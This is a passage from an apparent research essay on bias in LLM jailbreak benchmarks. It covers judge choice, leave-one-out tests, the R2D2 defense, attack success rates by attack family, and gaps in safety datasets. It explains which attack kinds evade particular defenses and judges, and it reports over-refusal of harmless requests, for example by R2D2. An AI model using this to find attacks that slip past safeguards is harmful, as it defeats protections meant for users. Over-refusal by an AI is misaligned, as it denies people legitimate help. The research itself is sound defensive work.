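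#### What stayed in the benchmark

The removals were also incomplete. Llama 3.3 70B remained the judge after Zhang and colleagues removed the Llama development models. They had picked this version so that Llama 3.1 70B would not judge its own answers, but the two models are closely related. An older Gemma model had written prompts for one of the attacks, and it kept that role when they removed Gemma 2 9B. Mixtral 8x7B helped write prompts for all four single-message attacks. Any effect of these models on the scores would have been present both before and after the removals.

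Removing a family may also change little because the remaining models have the same weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similarities in how the models represent text internally. If Llama and Gemma are alike in this respect, prompts chosen for breaking Gemma will also tend to break Llama's relatives. Similarly, removing a contributor in the retrieval test changes little when every contributor finds the same documents.

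The analysis provides less evidence about the development models, where the bias should be strongest. In a wider test, 10 of 13 outside models had a higher attack success rate than the development models' average, so the prompts worked on other models too. But Llama 2, which refuses unusually often, lowers that average and makes it easier to exceed.

Zhang and colleagues did not test how an attack would score on a benchmark built without it. Their benchmark ranks models, so the closest equivalent would be to remove one attack's prompts at a time and check whether the ranking changes. They added attacks one by one, but reported only that the average attack success rate rose.

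A more sensitive version of their test would use the prompts chosen for each request in turn, because scores on those prompts are further below 100%. It would also rebuild the benchmark several times with nothing removed, report the change for all ten models, and replace the judge and the prompt-writing models whenever their family was left out.

### Leaving out models and judges

Researchers leave out a model by deleting the prompts it wrote, the prompts found by attacking it, its votes, and its answers in the judge's data. For the MLCommons benchmark, they would have to choose every attack's settings again without Qwen.

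Finding every copy of a model can be hard. For example, MLCommons scored the same Qwen model that wrote prompts, but under a slightly different name, because the hosting company offered a compressed version. Maple and colleagues plan to match models by their underlying weights.

A judge can affect a benchmark both by voting on which prompts to include and by scoring the final answers. To separate these effects, researchers can repeat the selection with a different judge while keeping the original for scoring, then do the reverse. If the judge is a set of instructions run on a general-purpose model, they can also change the instructions while keeping the model fixed, as Mu did when comparing judges.

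To test a judge's training data, researchers can retrain the judge without one attack family and compare its verdicts on that family's answers with human labels. Errors on the other families should be reported separately from errors on the omitted one, since MLCommons (2026) found while developing its benchmark that a judge can have good overall accuracy and still have blind spots. Version 1.0 of the benchmark allows a simple first test, because two of its attacks were added too late to appear in the labeled data used to choose the judge. Researchers could have people label a sample of answers to those two attacks, then compare the judge's errors on them with its errors on the ten attacks in that data.

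Similar tests already exist for programs that detect malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains a detector on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and compares this with leaving out a whole category of attack. Judges need to be tested both ways, because answers collected by one research group may be formatted or labeled in similar ways even when they come from different attacks.

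In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), researchers tested a detector on four families of attacks meant to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, leaving out one family at a time. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the prompts from the missing family, with no false alarms. This result is hard to interpret because the detector may have learned something general about such attacks, or the four families may just resemble one another.

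### What builders have to publish, and what it costs

Anyone who wants to run these tests needs:

- every candidate request and prompt, including the rejected ones, with the attack and models that produced it;
- each trial result that counted toward the selection, and the judge that decided it;
- the judge's training and validation answers, with their labels and the attack and model behind each one;
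- all the answers behind the published scores;
- the code and random seeds for the selection and for training the judge.

Builders are most likely to throw away the rejected candidates, but without them nobody can replace what the test deletes.

Some builders have good reasons to keep this material private. MLCommons, for example, withholds its attack prompts and the models in its judge, but it keeps the full records and lets authorized auditors see them under controlled conditions. An auditor could run the test and publish only the changes in score and rank, identifying attacks by broad category.

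The amount of computing this test needs depends on what the benchmark's builders saved. If they kept every candidate and trial result, leaving out a family of attacks or models only requires deleting its entries and repeating the selection, which takes little computing. Running the attacks again can take a great deal. Even a shortened version of one attack would have taken Zhang and colleagues more than seven days on a high-end graphics processor, so they shortened it further. Some attacks also have no usable code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) points out that a published attack can't be included in any measurement until someone writes working code for it.

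Retraining judges adds to the work. In the invented example, ten rebuilds with nothing removed and ten for each of the four families would require 50 judges. Each judge would score 800 answers per target model, for a total of 40,000 verdicts per model. The human labeling grows much more slowly, because people only need to read the answers on which the judges disagree and a sample of the rest. A group without the resources for the full test could start with the families that have the most overlaps in the provenance table, plus a few rebuilds with nothing removed to measure the noise.

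## Testing a defense on attacks the benchmark left out

Developers use the same benchmarks to test defenses, such as extra safety training or a filter that screens a model's input and output. If they trained a defense on the benchmark's attacks, or on similar ones, it will probably score better than it would against an unfamiliar attack. Choosing between versions of a defense has the same effect, because developers tend to keep whichever version gets the lowest ASR. Researchers can find out how much of the score depends on familiarity by withholding a whole family of attacks until the final test.

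### What can produce a low attack success rate

Suppose a defended model has an ASR of 5%. The model may be robust in general, but there are at least three other explanations, and more than one can apply.

| Why the ASR is low | What a further test would find |
|---|---|
| The model is robust in general | ASR stays low on unfamiliar attacks, and the model still answers harmless requests |
| The defense recognizes the formats of known attacks | ASR rises on an unfamiliar attack |
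| The defense refuses anything in those formats | The model refuses harmless requests in the same formats |
| The judge misreads the defended model's answers | People find harmful answers that the judge counted as failures |

The attack may also have been weak to begin with. The MLCommons attacks, for example, did not make three of the larger models any less safe, so a defense added to those models could appear to stop attacks that would have failed without it. Running every attack on the undefended model too would show which ones worked before the defense was added.

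Automated judges need checking because a defense can change how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues reexamined a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's requests. An automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a highly statistically significant difference. Human labelers rated 92% and 90% safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

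Rescoring with judges from several developers can rule out an error peculiar to one developer's judges. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did this for a defense that detects harmful requests and steers the model's internal activity toward refusal. All four judges agreed on only 72.8% of prompts, but the large drop in attack success rate doesn't depend on the choice of judge. With the defense, the rate fell from 96% to 1.5% under one judge from outside the Llama family and from 78% to 2% under the other.

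### R2D2, a defense trained on one kind of attack

HarmBench came with its own defense, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against a single string-search attack, updating the attack's prompts as the model changed. The training made the model less likely to produce the set phrase of agreement that the attack targeted and more likely to produce a fixed refusal. It also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

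The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no training in refusing harmful requests. These are their attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests:

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| The string search used in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Six other string-search attacks | 60.5% to 62.8% | 0% to 5.5% |
| Prompts a language model wrote without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
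| Hand-written jailbreaks found online | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| No attack | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks improved by a genetic search | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Prompts a language model wrote over several rounds | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Refinement by an attacking model | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Branching refinement, prompts reused from another model | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Branching refinement by an attacking model | 66.5% | 60.8% |

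R2D2 stopped more than nine in ten of the string-search attacks that worked on Zephyr, but fewer than one in ten of the branching refinement attacks. Persuasion had an ASR of 24.3% with the defense and 32.9% without it, so R2D2 reduced its success rate by only about a quarter.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that this kind of training can give broad robustness, since R2D2 did better than Zephyr on every attack. They noted that the gains were smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, and suggested training on several diverse attacks. Part of the improvement came simply from learning to refuse, because Zephyr complied with about two-thirds of the requests even without an attack.

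Beyer and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the target phrase. R2D2 resists attacks that aim for the phrase it learned to avoid, including the genetic search, but it doesn't resist refinement attacks, which depend much less on that phrase. Two rows of the table don't fit this explanation. R2D2 stopped most of the hand-written jailbreaks, even though they don't aim for any phrase. The prompts that a language model wrote over several rounds did aim for a target phrase, yet they worked 43.5% of the time.

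Another possibility is that R2D2 reacts to the wording of the request. String searches and hand-written jailbreaks leave the original request in the prompt, while most of the attacks that got through reword it. (The prompts written without feedback are an exception.) Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found more direct evidence that wording matters. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when they asked politely. They noticed the same pattern with harmful requests.

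They then wrote 40 harmless requests in the blunt style of HarmBench's requests. Zephyr answered all 40, but R2D2 answered only 17. Mazeika and colleagues had checked R2D2's usefulness on a general chat test, where it scored 6.0 and a comparable model scored 6.5. That test had not revealed the problem, probably because its questions are worded differently.

R2D2's compliance also depended on the kind of request. Without any attack, it complied with 1% of HarmBench's short standalone requests but 48% of the requests that came with background text. The string search it had trained against worked on none of the standalone requests and 21% of the others. One version of GPT-4 showed a similar gap without an attack, complying with 10% of the standalone requests and 52% of those with background text.

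Xhonneux and colleagues also developed two training methods that make small changes to a model's internal representation of a prompt instead of using written attacks. They tested both on 40 harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, one method lowered the ASR of a refinement attack only from 90% to 77.5%, and the model still answered every harmless request. The other lowered it to 7.5%, but the model then answered only about 64% of the harmless requests. Judged by ASR alone, the second method would look far better. On Phi-3-mini, however, the second method stopped the refinement attack completely, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests.

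### Which attacks are unfamiliar to a defense

Another defense easily stopped the refinement attack that R2D2 barely resisted. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), researchers trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse a fixed collection of jailbreaks about bomb-making. The refinement attack drew 338 flagged answers from the original model and one, a false positive, from the three trained versions combined. The researchers were not surprised, because the attack's prompts resembled the jailbreaks in the training data. All three versions remained vulnerable to a different kind of attack. The same attack family can therefore be a hard test for one defense and nearly repeat another's training data.

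Changing the attack family can change which of two defenses works better. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against a genetic search and a search driven by a language model, with 300 attempts for each combination. The safeguards included a guard model and an added prompt that primes the target model to refuse.

| Safeguard | ASR, genetic search | ASR, language-model search |
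|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the language-model search tried only 24. This difference may explain much of the gap in results for the refusal-priming prompt. It can't explain the guard's result, because the language-model search succeeded against the guard six times as often as the genetic search, with fewer tries. Someone who had tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard and discarded the refusal-priming prompt, which did better against the language-model search.

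There is also evidence that a defense can work well on attacks it wasn't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defense that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words in a text to one another. The researchers trained versions of it on different kinds of harmful prompt and tested each on a range of attacks.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Average share of attacks rejected | Over-refusal rate |
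|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| String search only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The version trained on plain requests did about as well as the version trained on all three kinds, even though its training included no attacks. This is good evidence that the defense doesn't rely on recognizing particular attack formats. But one attack can succeed far more often than the average suggests. If the average covered ten attacks and the defense stopped nine of them completely, the tenth could still succeed about 36% of the time.

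All these tests use attacks designed without regard to the defense, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defense often defeat it.

#### New requests are a different test

A defense may also do well because its developers trained it on the benchmark's requests. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test requests private. If the same attack works more often on private requests than on equally difficult published ones, the defense has probably learned the published ones.

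Testing a defense on new requests is no substitute for testing it on new attacks, however. HarmBench reserves some of its requests for testing and bars defenses from training on them. On those requests, the string search used to train R2D2 had an ASR of 6.3% against it, close to the 5.5% for the full set. Branching refinement reached 61.9% on the same requests, so a test that changed only the requests would have missed R2D2's main weakness.

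### How the mix of attacks changes the average

In an invented example, defense A has an ASR of 5% on the attack families used in its training and 45% on an unseen family. If w is the share of the benchmark's attacks that come from the unseen family, then

average ASR = 5% × (1 − w) + 45% × w = 5% + 40% × w

Defense B has an ASR of 15% on every family.

| Share of attacks from the unseen family | Defense A | Defense B |
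|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 9% | 15% |
| 25% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 100% | 45% | 15% |

Defense A looks three times as good as defense B on a benchmark that contains only familiar attacks, but three times as bad on one that contains only the unseen family. Benchmark builders can change the ranking without meaning to. With one familiar attack and one unseen attack, the average attack success rate against A is 25%, and A ranks below B. If the builders add eight more variants of the familiar attack, A's average falls to 9% and it ranks above B, although neither defense has changed.

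R2D2's average depends on the mix of attacks in the same way. Its mean over HarmBench's 15 attacks and the plain requests is 18.9%, lower than any other open model's except the three Llama 2 models'. But seven of those 15 attacks are string searches, and if they counted as one attack, R2D2's average would be 28.6%.

Ideally, the weights would match how often real attackers use each kind of attack, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic from which to estimate this. The weights would also shift once a defense was in use, because people tend to repeat what works. Someone who tried both a familiar attack and the unseen one on every request would break A on 45% to 50% of requests, whatever mix the benchmark used. Reporting the ASR for each family, along with the highest one, is therefore better than relying on an average.

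### A plan for testing a defense

1. **Group the attacks by mechanism.** Useful questions are what the attack changes, what it searches for, and whether the original request stays in the prompt. A random split would put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that one released set of attack prompts used the same underlying request throughout, with different strings attached. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests. They also tested those requests without the strings, which helps to show whether a detector reacts to the request or to the attack.
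2. **Keep one family unseen.** Developers should not use it to train the defense, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. They can then repeat the process with each of the other families, since a good result on one unseen family may not carry over to the next. Variety matters more than the number of attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), found that the newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dated from 2021.
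3. **Run the same attacks on the undefended model.** *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares combinations of defenses, keeps the attacks' query budgets fixed when it adds a defense.
4. **Put harmless requests into the same formats.** If the test includes role-play attacks, for example, it also needs harmless requests in role-play. Beyer and colleagues point out that over-refusal is cheap to measure because each prompt needs only one answer.
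5. **Have people label a sample of the answers.** Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for each new defense. The sample should include answers from both models and from the unseen family, as well as some that the judge counted as failed attacks.

With 100 requests per family, the margin of error is about 10 points either way for an ASR of 45% and about 4 points for an ASR of 5%. This sample is large enough to detect a gap the size of the one in the example, but too small to show that a defense works equally well on both families, since a real difference of several points could easily go unnoticed.

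### The value of stopping known attacks

A defense can be useful even if it stops only familiar attacks. Many people who want to misuse a chatbot lack the skill or patience to develop a new jailbreak and will copy one they find online. R2D2 cut the success rate of such prompts from 66% to 13.6%. Partial protection against unfamiliar attacks is useful too, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* argues about its guard model, which still stopped about 81% of the attempts by the language-model search.

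These results support the claim that a defense reduces harm from the attacks in the test, provided the developers also report how many harmless requests it refuses. If most real attackers use those attacks, the reduction could be large. The results don't show that the model is hard to jailbreak for someone who tries another method, or that the defense is better than a rival that has a higher attack success rate but was developed without the benchmark's attacks.

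## How shared benchmarks shape what a field studies

If a benchmark contains only familiar attacks, developers who care about their score have little reason to build defenses that stop unfamiliar attacks, because doing so won't raise it. People who design attacks and judges face the same incentive. Construction bias may therefore influence which research gets done as well as how it scores.

The feedback would work like this:

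1. A research group releases a set of requests, a judge and the code to run them. Anyone with a new attack can now test it without writing requests or paying people to label answers.
2. Reviewers already know the benchmark and can read the result at a glance, so papers that use it become easier to publish.
3. Those papers supply the attacks that the next papers have to beat, and often the judges and labeled answers too.
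4. Someone who wants to study an attack that the benchmark can't score, such as one that unfolds over 50 messages, has to build all of this from scratch and then persuade reviewers that it is sound. Few people try, so the work stays just as expensive for the next person.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, describe the early part of this process as a strength of machine learning. Well-funded institutions pay for the data, and an agreed score lets researchers see progress without waiting for slower methods such as peer review. But they also cite earlier work arguing that the need for record scores on established benchmarks is a barrier to new ideas.

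It is easy to show that researchers reuse what takes little effort to use, but much harder to show that other topics suffer as a result, because the papers researchers decide not to write go unrecorded. Information retrieval has the longest history of shared benchmarks, and it offers evidence on both sides of this question.

### What TREC was worth

NIST commissioned an assessment of what TREC achieved between 1991 and 2009. The resulting report, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), describes the field before TREC as a handful of companies and universities whose techniques were hard to compare. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest test collection in common use before it.

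A study of TREC estimated its benefits by asking researchers how much its resources were worth to them. By this estimate, every dollar spent on TREC returned between $3.35 and $5.07 to researchers. The lower figure counts only the organizations that answered, and the higher one extrapolates to the rest of the country. On average, respondents also credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009.

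These are the opinions of people who relied on TREC. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had used its test collections and 77 had attended its workshops. The 32% figure is especially doubtful because TREC may have had less influence on web search for most of the decade in question. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search, but he told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search declined from the early 2000s on because its collections hadn't grown to match those the search companies were using.

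Measured scores are firmer evidence. Chris Buckley, whose unusual run later exposed the bias in AQUAINT, worked with two colleagues to test each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly by 1997, and their own system had gained 20% to 25% a year on average. Measuring these gains required a shared collection, but nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened without TREC.

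TREC also made it easier to study new problems. It added separate tasks, called tracks, on video, spam and the search for legal evidence. Nearly half of the American respondents had used its collections for tasks that TREC didn't study, and two-thirds of the academics among them thought it had led more people to take graduate degrees in the field. A benchmark can therefore draw researchers toward neglected topics as well as away from them.

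### Gains that did not add up

In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) checked whether the gains that retrieval papers had reported since 1998 had accumulated in ad hoc search, the standard task of answering new questions from a fixed set of documents. Dozens of experiments had reported improvements, many statistically significant, but they found little evidence that the technology had improved overall.

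*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by the same researchers, tabulates scores from 108 papers at two leading conferences. On the 1998 TREC collection, which was typical, scores showed no upward trend over the decade. Many results published in 2008 were below the median of the systems that had taken part in TREC ten years earlier. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published on that collection since then.

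The papers could all report progress because they compared their systems with weak baselines, existing systems that scored below the best one. Suppose the best old system scores 0.30, and three papers each start from a baseline of 0.20 and raise it by 10%, to 0.22. Each improvement is real, but the best score is still 0.30. If the three techniques also worked on the best system and didn't overlap, together they would raise its score to about 0.40, but nobody has tried combining them.

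Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, added newer techniques to systems of varying quality. A technique's significant gain over a weak system was a poor predictor of its effect on a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse.

Kharazmi and colleagues also found that people had read too much into the 2009 result. The highest TREC scores usually came from systems that used each topic's full description, while many later papers used only its title. They found that on every collection, more than one later title-only result beat TREC's best title-only score, and on two collections most did. The 2009 researchers had also noted steady gains on one web search task. So the claim that a decade of work produced no progress is too strong, but the criticism of weak baselines is still valid.

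The shared collections aren't to blame for this, because they made it possible to compare results and many researchers didn't do so. Armstrong and colleagues found that the 108 papers used 83 variants of 11 base collections, because researchers kept taking subsets or mixing topics and documents from different years. Lin (2018) contrasts this with research on language processing, where researchers copy earlier results into each paper and add their own, effectively producing a leaderboard. He thinks reviewers there would probably reject the selective comparisons common in retrieval.

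Keeping a good record of past scores can lead researchers to new topics. The organizers of a yearly evaluation in music retrieval tracked the best results and noticed that scores on some tasks had stopped rising. Kharazmi and colleagues report that researchers responded by moving on to other problems.

Jailbreak papers can repeat the mistake made in retrieval research by comparing a new attack only with weak older ones, or by giving a strong existing attack too few attempts, as in the comparison of 392 answers with one. Such a paper then reports a large gain, and the next group may use the new attack as its baseline.

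Retrieval scores have risen again since language models arrived, but it isn't clear why. In *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks*, Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury (2026) analyzed 143 publications that used either of two popular TREC collections. On the 2020 Deep Learning passages, recent systems with language models scored 8.8% higher than the best system of 2020. On a collection from 2004, the gain since 2023 was about 20%. They also found signs that the models' training data included material from both collections. Scores fell when they left out the affected topics, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether the gains came from better methods or from memorization.

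### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how heavily machine learning researchers rely on a few datasets. They used a public catalog that links papers to datasets and tasks, such as recognizing faces or judging the tone of a review. Their main analysis covered 133 tasks and 26,691 papers.

For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Let xᵢ be the number of times papers used dataset i, n the number of datasets, and x̄ the average number of uses per dataset. Then

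G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if they all use the same one. Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small n. If papers on a task use five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times, G is 0.5 and the corrected value is 0.625.

By 2020, the median task had a corrected value of 0.60, so this example is close to typical. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, concentration had risen by an estimated 0.113 since 2015. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets built for a different task, even though researchers in most tasks had created more datasets than they had borrowed. Researchers at a few elite institutions had introduced the dominant datasets.

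The trend was weaker for language tasks, which are the tasks most similar to jailbreak research, and its direction for those tasks depended on the statistical model. The data also end before the first jailbreak benchmarks appeared. More importantly, a high Gini coefficient isn't evidence of harm. If every paper used one excellent test, the coefficient would be at its maximum and all the results would be comparable.

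### Borrowed definitions of harm

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on red teaming in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a review of 76 papers. In June 2025, they searched the main venues for research on language processing, AI and human-computer interaction. They then recorded where each paper got its risk taxonomy (its list of types of harm) and its definition of a harmful answer, which could come from more than one source.

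| What the papers did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reused an existing risk taxonomy | 53 | 69.7% |
| Proposed a new taxonomy | 4 | 5.3% |
| Used no taxonomy | 19 | 25.0% |
| Adopted a definition of harm from earlier work | 23 | 30.3% |
| Left the definition to the judging model | 18 | 23.7% |
| Developed their own definition | 5 | 6.6% |
| Gave no definition | 23 | 30.3% |

These papers reused AdvBench more than any other dataset, despite its many near-copies. To judge responses, 39 papers used a ready-made classifier, 35 used a language model with instructions, 14 used phrase matching, and 13 used human judges. Papers often combined these methods.

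Reusing taxonomies is a problem because the papers didn't share one definition, but took their taxonomies from more than 30 sources, including datasets, company policies and the categories built into moderation tools. The papers inherited the choices of the people who built those taxonomies without gaining comparable results. The review may overstate how common taxonomies are, because its search required the word "framework," "taxonomy" or "guideline" along with "red teaming." It also missed jailbreak papers that don't use the term "red teaming."

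#### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They put all 520 AdvBench requests to two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using two attacks, one a string search and one that disables the part of a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse. They scored the resulting 2,080 answers with eight judges of the kinds used in the 76 papers. Four were GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also labeled the 1,040 string-search answers by hand and found 48 successes.

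The table shows the ASR for the string search, with each judge's errors compared with the human labels.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench's judge | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
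| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama 2 looks more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 when scored by HarmBench's judge, but less than half as vulnerable when scored by OpenAI's tool. The human labels and the other six judges show little difference between the models. Only the difference found by OpenAI's tool, the least accurate judge, is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

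The two judges made different kinds of errors. HarmBench's judge missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, 14 of them in response to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, 32 of which contained stock refusal phrases. The tool is given only the answer, not the request, and can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

OpenAI's tool also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. A judge could discourage a line of research this way. Someone who developed an attack for producing fake news and scored it with either of these judges would see many of its successes counted as failures, and might reasonably give up on it.

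Some of those misses, however, depend on how success is defined. The labeler counted fake news as a success only if it could plausibly cause harm, but counted steps toward building a weapon even if they wouldn't work. HarmBench's judge is meant to check whether the answer is a clear example of what was requested. Another labeler might have agreed with the judge more often, and Wan and colleagues describe their labels as one reference point rather than the truth.

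The overall agreement rate understates how often the judges disagreed about successful attacks. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but in 918 of those cases they judged the attack a failure. They split on the other 112 answers, which included 39 of the 48 labeled successes. The ASR also depended on the rating cutoff. When one GPT-4o judge rated answers from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

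The choice of judge did not reverse large differences between attacks. Every judge rated the attack that disables refusal far above the string search, by 58 to 91 points on Llama 3. The choice matters more in close comparisons, which are common once a field has settled on a benchmark and researchers are competing for small gains.

### What gets less attention

Two reviews of safety datasets show what researchers have built, and so where a newcomer would find ready-made tests. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, examined 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks, which partly overlap with those datasets.

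The clearest gap is in languages other than English. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) were in English only and 10 in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each, and the other 16 combined English with other languages. The dataset with the most languages covered 106, but by machine translation from English. Attacks that translate English requests into rare languages don't fill this gap. They test whether an English speaker can get around a refusal, not whether a model is safe for people who speak those languages or recognizes harms specific to the places where they live.

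Long conversations are also scarce in benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) relied on single exchanges with a model. A request that looks harmless on its own can be part of a harmful plan spread over many messages, and single-exchange tests can't detect this.

There is less evidence about agents, which are models that take actions with tools such as a web browser. Yu and colleagues describe weaknesses in tool use and multi-step reasoning as largely unexplored, but they don't count them separately. Some tests exist, and at least one paper in Wan and colleagues' review took its taxonomy from AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behavior by agents. The other review left out datasets for models that write code, so its counts can't settle the question.

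Very few of the 144 datasets came from ordinary chatbot use. About half were written by hand, usually by the researchers themselves. Röttger and colleagues point out that jailbreak tests may resemble the behavior of sophisticated attackers but are of little use for assessing the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm.

Reusing older datasets can carry these gaps into new ones. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets (23.3%) took some or all of their material from older ones, and in 2024, 34 of 59 (57.6%) did. A new dataset sampled from English requests will also be in English unless someone translates it and checks the translation. Röttger and colleagues see the rise in reuse as a sign that the field is maturing, which may be true even if reuse also preserves gaps.

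### Other explanations for the gaps

These counts show that some topics have few tests. They don't show that the popular benchmarks are the reason.

English dominated language research long before jailbreak benchmarks existed, so the benchmarks can't have started the neglect of other languages. A more likely cause is who builds the datasets. Sixteen of the 20 organizations that published the most were in the United States, and researchers tend to write tests in a language they can check.

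Other topics may simply be harder to study. In a long conversation, each message depends on the model's last answer, so conversations with different models soon diverge and a fixed script no longer fits. To test an agent safely, researchers have to build an imitation of the websites or programs it would use. These difficulties would exist even if nobody had published AdvBench. But a good benchmark helps make a hard topic easier to study, so the two explanations overlap.

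The history of safety datasets is also evidence against a strong version of the feedback. Between 2018 and 2021, 14 of the 25 new datasets tested for social bias. Broad safety tests then became prominent in 2022, and jailbreak datasets began to multiply in the second half of 2023. Bias should have stayed the main subject if established tests determined what researchers studied. Interest in chatbots after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 evidently influenced researchers more than the existing tests did.

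Outside academic papers, the problem may be too little sharing. Röttger and colleagues examined the 29 releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular chatbot leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen came with some safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on private data that nobody else could check. Developers used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once. Jailbreak research was in a similar state before HarmBench. Röttger and colleagues want more standardization, because buyers and regulators can't compare models that were tested differently.

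Developers have been somewhat slow to move to newer datasets, however. The five open datasets they used most in their releases all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the 144 datasets had appeared in 2023 or later. Röttger and colleagues argue that two of the five, which ask a model to continue a piece of text, no longer resemble the way people use chatbots.

### Data that would separate the causes

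The most useful evidence would come from following topics before and after they got a benchmark, and comparing them with similar topics without one. Suppose researchers published 10 papers on attacks through long conversations in the year before a benchmark for them appeared, and 40 in a later year. If papers on a similar topic without a benchmark rose from 10 to 30 over the same period, general growth would explain 20 of the 30 extra papers, and the benchmark could account for about 10.

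This comparison works only if interest in the two topics would otherwise have grown at a similar rate. Builders often choose a topic because interest in it is already rising, which makes the benchmark look more influential than it was. TREC's tracks could help because they began and ended on known dates. A researcher could compare the tracks that went ahead with proposals the organizers rejected, and look at tracks that closed for lack of money or staff rather than lack of interest. If the number of papers on a topic dropped after its track closed for such a reason, the track had probably been sustaining that work.

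Studying the influence of peer review would require different evidence. Some conferences publish reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Researchers could use these to check how often reviewers ask for results on a familiar benchmark, and whether they reject otherwise similar papers more often when those results are missing. Other experts would have to rate the papers without seeing the decisions, since weaker papers may be both less likely to use a standard benchmark and more likely to be rejected for other reasons. This would still miss projects that people dropped before submitting a paper, which only interviews or funding applications could reveal.

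Researchers could test whether cost is the main obstacle by recording the hours, computing and labeling each kind of study takes, then seeing what happens when someone pays for them. If a funder supplied a free conversation test with a validated judge and hardly anyone used it, the lack of a benchmark would no longer be a good explanation.

The judges should be tested separately. People could label answers to attacks in Swahili, say, or at the end of 30-message conversations, and count how many successful attacks the standard judges miss. A high miss rate would mean that researchers who study these attacks get low scores for work that succeeds. If the judges were accurate and few researchers still studied these attacks, the reason would be something other than the scoring.

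## Building a benchmark that is fair to new methods

Whatever keeps researchers on familiar topics, a benchmark's builders can try to score unfamiliar methods fairly. They have to do most of that work before anyone tests a new method on the benchmark, starting with choosing who contributes to it.

### Contributors that work differently

Two old TREC collections needed far fewer groups for reliable rankings when some of the runs involved human help. This suggests choosing attacks for a jailbreak benchmark by mechanism and including some that people carry out by hand. Maple and colleagues took at least one attack from each of eight categories of mechanism, so that no single kind could fill the MLCommons benchmark. Their judge failed on one attack, and dropping that attack left its category without results.

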